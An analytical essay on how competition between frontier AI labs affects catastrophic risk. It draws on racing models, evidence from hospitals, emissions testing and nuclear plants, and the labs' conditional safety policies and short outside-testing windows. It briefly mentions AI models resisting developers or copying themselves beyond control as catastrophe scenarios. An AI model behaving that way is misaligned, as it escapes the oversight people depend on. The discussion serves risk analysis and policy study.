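Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

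Write V for the amount by which H would fall if every lab took one month longer. A lab that slows down alone lowers H by only V/N, where N is the number of labs. Waiting also costs it something. Its profits come later, and it is less likely to win the prize. It accepts the month only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that another month of delay has to clear:

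V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's main case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Loss of value when profits come a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | How strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of the prize | 0.075 per month |
| π | The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |

With three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. A racing lab will therefore wait another month only if that would cut H by at least about 0.083.

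Under a rule that binds every lab at once, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%. All the labs arrive together, so no lab's chance of the prize changes and the full reduction in hazard counts. The labs would jointly accept a month that cut H by 0.01, though each would refuse it on its own.

The lab that arrives first doesn't necessarily win the prize. With Gan's value for κ, a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level. A lead of seven weeks, about the median time a leader has recently stayed on top, would raise the chance only to 36%.

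| What the labs do | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race for the prize, but count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Choose separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
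| Follow a common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69-month path is very close to a halt. It reaches the end only because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even 0.06% of it is a large amount after 69 months. A government would find a one-year delay much easier to defend to voters, but that would still leave a 47% chance of disaster.

The uncounted risk and the prize raise the probability of disaster far more together than either does alone. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight of every other reason to hurry, including the prize, so no single percentage can measure how much of the danger comes from the prize. If we remove the prize first, the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If we first make the labs count all the hazard they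 add, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%.

### What the numbers assume

Gan took the 75% probability of disaster and the 18-month race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, and set κ at the value that would make three labs choose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be if labs believed they faced a 75% chance of disaster and hurried anyway. It can't show that real labs hurry because of a prize. A simpler explanation is that they think the danger is much smaller.

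Gan also tries a 25% probability of disaster under racing. The hurdle for a racing lab falls to 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule would still cut the probability of disaster to about 4%. But the prize now accounts for 44% of the gap on average, and the uncounted risk accounts for more.

The calculation doesn't work if the risk of disaster is below about 12%, because labs would then spend more than half their computing on capability research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher, since those surveys didn't ask people to assume one. Even so, anyone who puts the risk near 10% has little reason to blame the prize for the labs' speed.

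The case for delay also depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the probability of disaster from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. Someone who thinks researchers can learn little about dangerous models before building them should therefore expect less from delay than Gan does.

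Safety work reduces the risk of disaster less when labs are free to choose their own speed. When Gan raises the share of computing spent on safety from 5% to 25%, each lab feels safer and races harder, so the probability of disaster falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety work would reduce it to about 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

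### More labs, or one careful lab

Adding labs raises the hurdle because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the risk and has more rivals from whom it could take the prize.

| Number of labs | Hurdle for another month | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that an extra lab adds danger only by making everyone hurry. If each lab also brings its own hazard, labs may slow down a little as their number grows. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rose with each additional lab, from one to five.

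In Gan's model, every new lab has its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed stock of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. The paper also finds that more firms mean more speed and more danger. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer from any disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win.

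For example, a hypothetical firm would lose $20 billion in a disaster. If it stays out of the race, the chance of disaster is 40%, so it expects to lose $8 billion. If it joins, the chance rises to 42%, but it also gains a one-in-five chance of winning $10 billion if there is no disaster. This lowers its expected loss to about $7.2 billion, so it joins, even though it would much prefer that nobody raced.

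Giving each lab more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because labs spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting every lab's chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few labs. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each one more support.

Rivalry can also make firms too slow. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), a firm may delay releasing a new kind of AI to learn from a rival's experience first. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary accidents but not about shared disasters, since a firm can learn from a rival's mistake only if the firm survives it. Choi et al. also find that firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are alike.

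One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. When one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of disaster falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model rivals also slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, a lab can't assume that others will follow a small act of restraint. With three labs, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

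Gan's other remedy is immediate publication. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, so none would be rewarded for moving faster than the others. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs, and each would then take into account all the danger its research added. In the model, the labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without being ordered to.

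In practice, a lab could keep some research private or publish it a few months late, and either would restore part of the prize. Foreign rivals could also read the published results. Gan treats the danger as loss of control, leaving out the criminals and terrorists who might use what the labs published. Releasing a finished open-weight model isn't the same as publishing research, because the lab may already have a better model.

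### When labs will stop if their rivals stop

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed and keep to it, so a lab that secretly broke a promise to slow down would face no response. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms can respond. In their model, two firms each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. The danger comes from development and ends once both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built, but earns less if its rival continues.

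While the danger is small, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the danger is large enough, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, they do stop, because they eventually reach a point where a firm would gain nothing by going further even if its rival stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes past that point.

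If a firm learns only later that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses business in the meantime, and the danger continues. With slow enough news, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, though, endless racing can persist only if news takes more than 15 times as long to arrive as a race takes, on average, to end in disaster.

Distrust does more damage. Each firm may fear that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, both firms race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is reasonable. Between 9% and 17%, two reasonable firms may either stop at once or race for ever. Above 17%, endless racing becomes less likely, and at 50% the probability that two reasonable firms never stop is at most about 4%. Real labs might need much more trust, because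 disaster is so likely in the example that both firms have a very strong reason to stop.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can even make things worse. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is reasonable, they can stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. When it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 units, a firm can risk stopping first, because a reasonable rival would follow almost at once.

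Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that information can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it often helps. The two results concern different kinds of information. A team that knows how able a rival is can judge how much safety it must give up to win, whereas a firm that knows a rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. Labs that wanted to slow down would therefore do better to let others verify that they are holding back than to publish how close they are to overtaking one another.

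*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow, pause and restart AI development. Safety measures improve at a steady speed, g, expressed as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. A disaster can happen only while AI is ahead of safety measures. Pacing means developing AI no faster than safety improves. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The effective hazard summarises how dangerous a full-speed race would be.

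| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety improves at half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. Each can discourage cheating by threatening to race if the other does, so pacing can last without a contract. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold depends on labs being unable to retaliate.

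Retaliation works only if labs can detect cheating, but a lab can keep its best models secret. If safety improves half as fast as labs can advance their models, a lab that secretly races for six months gains three months on a rival that keeps its promise. Cheating becomes more tempting the longer labs can hide their models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track models inside the labs before release.

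Their models have only two firms, and trust is probably harder to establish among more. If a lab has four rivals and thinks each has an 80% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, it should expect only a 41% chance that all four will.

### Would one lab be safer?

If more labs mean more danger, one lab seems best. With a single lab, Gan's hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule. The lab has nobody to beat and no rivals' losses to ignore, so it takes 69 months and accepts a 6% chance of disaster.

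But that 6% is what suits the lab. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lab is worth $1 trillion and that waiting another month would lower the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Waiting would cost the lab 0.25% of its value, or $2.5 billion, and save it an expected $1 billion, so it won't wait. If the disaster would also do $50 trillion of harm to everybody else, waiting would save the public an expected $50 billion. People would lose something too, for example by getting new medicines a month later, but a lab deciding for its own profit has no reason to weigh the public's gains and losses properly. Gan acknowledges that the common rule in the model leaves out losses beyond the labs as well as consumers' gains. Labs writing a rule for themselves would have no more reason than a monopoly to weigh these properly.

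The monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* behaves in much the same way. It stops when the next step would add more to the risk of disaster, in percentage terms, than to its profits. If a step would raise profits by 3% and add a 2% chance of a disaster that killed millions, it would go ahead. But it would stop no later than two rivals would. In one of the paper's examples, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two rivals could go on to about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high.

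Merging the labs might not help when the danger is too small to worry them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms facing a low effective hazard earn more if both race than if both pace themselves, so they wouldn't want even an enforceable agreement to slow down. That danger could still be far too high for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of society's losses, which is a reason to make labs pay for the harm they do, however many labs there are.

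A merger would also weaken the pressure to fix ordinary mistakes, and it would not end the race with foreign labs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the United States and China undervalue the chance to wait because each thinks coming second would threaten its existence. A public project that put safety first would avoid most of these objections. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can help in some circumstances.

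### When competition should serve safety

Competition should make AI safer when buyers can see the danger, the people who decide bear the harm, someone can correct errors in time, and the prize for being first is small. A bank's chatbot that invents charges meets the first three conditions fairly well. The bank sees the complaints, pays the refunds, and can switch to another lab's model next month. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly predicts that fierce competition will encourage considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but that AI companies will neglect unlikely catastrophes.

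An accountant can't see that a model would resist its developers in rare circumstances, and even a lab that could see it might not bear enough of the harm. Courts could give labs the same motive as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model by making them pay for harm to strangers, but a company can't pay more than it owns. A lab worth $1 trillion that did $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it, and if the disaster killed enough people, the courts might not survive to collect the money.

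Firms in a market also learn from failure. When a firm sells something dangerous, its customers leave and its competitors avoid the same mistake. Hayek's case for competition relies on this kind of discovery. Firms can learn this way from a bad chatbot, and perhaps even from a serious cyberattack, but not from an error that destroys the whole industry or a model that copies itself beyond anyone's control, because nobody would get a second attempt.

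The size of the prize is the most disputed of the four conditions. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge soon leaks to competitors, who copy it, and that AI products have few network effects, meaning they don't become much more useful as more people use them. If so, the advantage of being first wouldn't last long, and the close rankings of late 2026 support that view. But leaders may expect a much larger prize at the next stage, if AI begins to speed up its own development and a short lead turns into a long one. That expectation would make labs hurry even if it turned out to be wrong.

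A policy can improve one of these conditions and worsen another. Publishing every discovery immediately would shrink the prize, but nobody can take back a published method if it turns out to help people build weapons.

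## Evidence from other industries on competition and safety

The four conditions under which competition should serve safety come from theory, but economists have measured whether competition made firms more or less careful in several industries. The government introduced competition among English hospitals twice, under different rules, and death rates rose in one case and fell in the other.

### English hospitals, with and without competition on price

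Until 1991, local health authorities ran the hospitals in their areas. The government then made the hospitals independent, and they had to win contracts from the authorities by negotiating over price and quality. The authorities knew what each hospital charged and how long its patients waited, but very little about how well it treated them.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, compared deaths after heart attacks between 1991 and 1999 at hospitals with many and few rivals within a 30-minute drive. Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates. The gap was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition hardest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology. City hospitals differ from rural ones in many ways, but most of those differences don't change with government policy, so the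 timing makes competition a plausible cause.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), the published version of the study, concludes that hospitals with rivals also shortened waiting times, which buyers could see, while letting unmeasured quality fall. The main doubt is whether heart attack care is representative of a hospital's other work. Ambulances usually take heart attack patients to the nearest hospital, regardless of quality, so a hospital could neglect emergency care without losing business and spend the savings on planned surgery. The researchers accept that overall quality might have risen.

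The second test began in 2006, when family doctors had to start offering patients a choice of five hospitals. The government set a fixed price for almost every treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) tested whether death rates fell more between 2003 and 2007 where hospitals had more rivals. They calculated market concentration mainly from how far patients lived from each hospital, because good hospitals attract patients from further away, which affects how competitive their markets look.

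"Death by Market Power", a study of a 2006 reform that promoted competition between English hospitals, found that the death rate after heart attacks was 2.46% lower where the market was 10% less concentrated. That is roughly one life a year at an average hospital, where about 13% of these patients died. Deaths from all causes fell by about 0.7%, and hospitals with more rivals also discharged patients sooner without spending more. The same comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, showed no effect.

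The reform had a smaller effect than the 10% figure suggests, because concentration fell by only about 3% on average. The researchers estimated that this reduced hospital deaths by 0.2% and saved 3,354 years of life, worth about £227 million, compared with a yearly National Health Service budget of around £100 billion.

### Why the death rates moved in opposite directions

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital treats 1,000 patients for a fixed price of £5,000 each, at a cost of £4,500 each, and so makes a profit of £500,000. It could improve its care by spending another £100 per patient. If it has few rivals and the improvement attracts only 50 more patients, its profit falls to £420,000. If it has many rivals and takes 300 patients from them, its profit rises to £520,000, so competition gives it a reason to improve.

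More generally, write p for the fixed price, c for the cost of treating a patient, q for quality and D for the number of patients. A little more quality pays if

(p − c) · dD/dq > D · dc/dq.

The left side is the profit from the patients the improvement attracts, and the right side is the cost of treating everyone else better. Rivals make patients more responsive to quality, which raises dD/dq. This encourages better care as long as the price exceeds the cost. If the price is below the cost, the hospital loses money on every new patient, so rivals give it a reason to let quality slip and send patients elsewhere.

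In the 1990s, demand for a hospital's services barely responded to differences in quality that the health authorities couldn't observe. A hospital that spent £100 less on each patient's care could offer a lower price and win a contract, and nobody would notice the extra deaths for years. Official death rates for heart attacks came out only in 1999. Fixed prices meant that hospitals could no longer win contracts by cutting spending on care to lower their prices. Economic theory makes no general prediction about quality when hospitals also compete on price, because the result depends on how well buyers can judge price and quality.

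The formula also helps explain a less favourable result of the 2006 reform. *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements after the reform and made patients wait longer for them. This is probably because hospitals lost more money on these operations at the official prices.

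### Doubts about the hospital studies

The 2006 reform let patients choose a hospital for planned treatment, but its best-known benefit was for heart attack patients, who couldn't choose. Gaynor and colleagues suggest competition made managers run the whole hospital better. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, reply that managers busy attracting surgical patients could just as easily have neglected emergencies. They also found no significant relation between a hospital's overall death rate and how much its patients benefited from hernia or hip operations. Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, says researchers don't understand how competition for planned treatment would affect emergency care.

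A national programme to improve heart care was also under way. Gaynor and colleagues answer that deaths from other causes fell too, and that the programme's main contribution, wider use of clot-dissolving drugs, came mostly in rural areas with little competition. This is a good reply, but it still doesn't explain what the managers did. Surveys found that patients rarely used published information on quality and relied on their family doctors, who had little reliable information either. But hospitals with low death rates in 2003 gained more patients than those with high ones, so some patients or doctors seem to have been choosing on quality.

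Bevan and Skellern support letting patients choose a hospital "as an end in itself" because it gives people more control over their care, a reason that has little to do with death rates. A person could therefore find the medical evidence inconclusive and still want hospitals to compete, much as Sen valued the freedom to choose apart from what people get by choosing.

Frontier AI labs resemble the hospitals of the 1990s more than those of 2007, because labs compete on price and buyers can't easily see rare failures. But customers can try several AI models in an afternoon, and patients can't compare hospitals this way, so labs probably can't hide common faults for as long as hospitals did.

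### Drivers who wanted to pass

Fixed prices don't help if customers want less safety. In New York State, the government sets the price that private garages charge to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers whose cars fail must usually pay for repairs, so they have a reason to prefer a garage that will pass their cars anyway.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant that about one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival probably had about three times that effect. The researchers estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no garage had had a rival that close.

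Garages had good reason to be lenient. Drivers were 11% less likely to come back the next year if their car had failed. A regular repair customer was also worth far more than the test fee, which was $11 in most of the state and about $27 around New York City. New garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded about four times as strongly to each rival. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

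The state conducted nearly 7,000 inspections of garages in 2010, some undercover, and took away 66 licences. A better test seems to have done more than these inspections to prevent cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the car then has to be driven before all its sensors are ready for a test. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 take the test with two sensors unready, but allowed newer cars only one, so cheating was harder with the newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on those for the newer ones.

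Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open and may prefer places that differ in other ways. The results for police cars and newer models make most innocent explanations less likely. The effect of competition is small compared with the fraud that happens anyway. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed because of cheating.

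An AI customer who finds safety refusals annoying is like the driver, but most AI customers also want a model that works reliably. The garages more closely resemble outside testers whom a lab chooses and pays. If several testers compete for the lab's business, the strictest may get the least work. Brookings' proposal for an official minimum standard would therefore work better if the government, rather than the lab, chose the tester.

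### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Companies that borrow by selling bonds pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. The company wants a high rating, but investors need an accurate one. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated this business for decades. A third, Fitch, grew large enough to threaten them in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), compared industries and years in which Fitch's market share was larger or smaller. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Those ratings also less closely matched the interest rates investors demanded and were worse at predicting which companies would fail to repay. If borrowers had become safer, ratings would have risen without becoming less accurate.

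The main doubt is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in ways the data didn't capture. When Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang controlled for lasting differences between industries in 2015, they found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. The emissions study is therefore much stronger evidence that competing inspectors become lenient, even though the credit rating example is better known.

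Competition can discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study of many firms in which those under more competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Firms that misbehaved also did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only if they had serious competition. This makes sense when customers dislike the misconduct and can go elsewhere. But a garage gains customers by passing cars that should fail an emissions test, so in that case competition encourages misconduct. Firms under more pressure may also differ in other ways, and such a study can count only the misconduct that is discovered.

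### Races to publish protein structures

When scientists work out a protein's three-dimensional shape, they deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive records how sharp the experimental data were and how well the proposed shape fits them, so researchers can compare the quality of work on different proteins. The first team to publish gets most of the credit.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They estimated how important each protein would have seemed before anyone solved its structure. The more important proteins attracted more teams, who finished faster and did poorer work. This is the opposite of what society would want, since many other scientists rely on the most important structures, for example to design drugs.

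To check whether important proteins might simply be harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to work out many structures rather than to win races. For these groups, a protein's importance had much less effect on speed and quality. Their scientists may have differed in other ways, but difficulty alone can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of team.

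Scientists also seem to overestimate the benefit of finishing first. In a related study, Hill and Stein found that a team that lost a race received about 20% fewer citations than the winner, and that structural biologists expected a much greater loss. Of these cases, this is the most similar to a race between frontier labs, because the teams are doing research and fear that someone else will finish first. Labs might overestimate the benefit too. Haste does much less harm in structural biology, though, because another team can solve a poor structure again.

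### Nuclear plants after electricity deregulation

American electricity companies traditionally charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states let power plants compete to sell electricity, and utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, using records of events such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had already found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it raised reactors' operating efficiency by about 10%, mainly because the reactors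 shut down less often and for less time.

A reactor costs almost as much when it is idle as when it is running, but under market prices it earns nothing while idle, so an owner who prevents faults makes more money. Under the old rules, a utility could usually recover much of its cost from customers even when a plant ran badly.

Hausman's study is stronger evidence about profit than about rivalry. A nuclear plant sells nearly all the power it can produce at the market price, so its owner doesn't have to beat another plant to a customer or a discovery. The records also can't show whether a meltdown became more likely. To use invented figures, each reactor might have had a one-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, which new owners then doubled. Over ten years, the chance of at least one meltdown among 50 reactors would rise from about 5% to about 10%, so most likely there would be none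 either way.

Avoiding a shutdown and avoiding a disaster sometimes require different decisions. In 2001 regulators wanted the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to stop the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the regulators let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The case shows that an owner's interest in keeping a plant running can discourage precautions as well as encourage them. It isn't evidence against Hausman's result, because Davis-Besse hadn't been sold to an independent company.

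A lab has a similar interest in preventing faults that take its service offline, but delaying a new model to look for a hidden danger is more like stopping the reactor.

### How well the four conditions fit

The table compares the cases with the four conditions. Some entries are debatable, especially for hospitals, where the patient, the family doctor and the health authority all had some influence.

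| Case | Could buyers see the danger? | Did those who decided bear the harm? | Could someone correct errors in time? | Was the prize for being first small? | Care or accuracy under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the 1990s, heart attacks | No | No, health authorities chose | Slowly | Yes | Worse |
| Hospitals after 2006, heart attacks | Partly | Partly | Usually | Yes | Better |
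| Hospitals after 2006, hips and knees | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes | Worse |
| Emissions tests | Yes | No | Usually | Yes | Worse |
| Credit ratings | Investors often couldn't | No | Sometimes | Yes | Probably worse |
| Protein structures | Partly | Only a little | Yes | No | Worse |
| Nuclear plants | No, but inspectors could | For ordinary faults | Usually | Yes | No worse, perhaps better |

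The factor that best explains the differences between these industries is whether the people making the decisions bear the harm. Drivers breathe only a little of their own pollution, bond issuers don't lose money when an investor trusts a flattering rating, and scientists who publish a poor structure leave others to deal with its flaws. Nuclear owners, by contrast, paid for the ordinary faults that Hausman measured, and those faults didn't increase.

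Information about danger leads to safer choices only among people who want to avoid it. The health authorities of the 1990s would presumably have preferred hospitals where fewer patients died, so better information might have changed their decisions. But a driver who knows his car pollutes heavily has more reason to look for a garage that is lenient on emissions tests. Similarly, publishing safety test results may help a bank choose a reliable AI model, but it could also help a criminal find the one with the weakest safeguards.

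The result for hip and knee replacements does not fit the four conditions well. Patients could choose their hospital, they suffered if the operation went wrong, and no hospital gained much by being first, yet quality fell where there were more rivals. The conditions leave out whether a firm makes money from the customers a better product attracts. This could also matter for AI. A lab that charges a flat monthly fee may lose money on its heaviest users, and one that sells below cost to survive a price war may have little reason to attract more users by making its models safer.

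Protein research is the only case with a large prize for being first, so it can't show how much that condition matters compared with the other conditions. The evidence is even less informative about errors that nobody can correct, because people in all these industries could usually learn from a failure and do better next time, even if the improvement came too late for a particular patient or investor.

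None of the firms faced a shared risk of catastrophe either. Nuclear power comes closest. A meltdown at one plant would not destroy reactors in distant states, but it could turn the public against all of them, and American law makes every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at any plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners set up a joint organisation to inspect one another's plants, and they kept it when they began to compete.

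Most of these industries also had a regulator. Officials inspected English hospitals after 2006, sent undercover cars to garages in New York, and could shut down a nuclear plant. The good results for hospitals and reactors are therefore evidence about competition under supervision, and it would be risky to expect the same from unsupervised frontier labs. The emissions tests are a more worrying precedent, because competition made garages more lenient even though the state could take away their licences.

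## Evidence from AI labs and from experiments on races

Frontier labs have had much less supervision than hospitals, garages or nuclear plants, and most of their safety rules began as voluntary promises. Two of the labs have since added exceptions to those promises that depend on what their rivals do. These texts are the most reliable evidence of how competition affects the labs, because readers can check them directly instead of relying on leaks or interviews.

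### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures it will take whatever others do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

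The policy's main argument is that public safety depends on all the labs together. If a careful lab stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It abandoned the pledge because it expected that keeping it might one day lead to this situation, not because a rival had overtaken it during a pause.

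The company put more stress on its rivals when speaking to the press. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

Anthropic's announcement of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes two further difficulties that have little to do with rivals. First, Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, some safeguards planned for later models may be impossible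 for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

A lab with no rivals would also have faced both difficulties and had to choose between a very long pause and a weaker promise, although the pause would have harmed it less.

Anthropic still promises to delay models that could squeeze two years of recent AI progress into one, under either of two conditions. The first is that it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The second is that all its close rivals can make that case and it can't match them. It promises no delay when rivals are close and at least one of them is careless. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave similarly, since each will stop if the other does. But Anthropic itself judges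 which situation it is in, and when the leading lab changes every few weeks, it will rarely be sure of a clear lead.

OpenAI had already published its own exception in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may relax its requirements if another lab releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other lab's.

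This is partly reasonable, because if a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a careless lab's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect the public less than they did. But the most careless lab then influences how far every other lab may relax its safeguards. To take invented figures, if OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model that blocked half of them, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still have the stronger safeguards. Only its own judgment about overall risk would stop it. The clause permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards, but doesn't show that it has.

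### How long outside testers get

The best-known claim that rivalry has weakened safety comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with OpenAI's new model, o3. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Its sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

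Published documents support part of this. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing times that labs and testers have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of its work. The table shows some of these times.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
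| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
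| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had at least two weeks with o3, so not every tester was limited to "days". Testing times also have not fallen steadily since 2024. METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's rivals were close behind it in both cases. But every test in the table was shorter than 20 working days, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least that long as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

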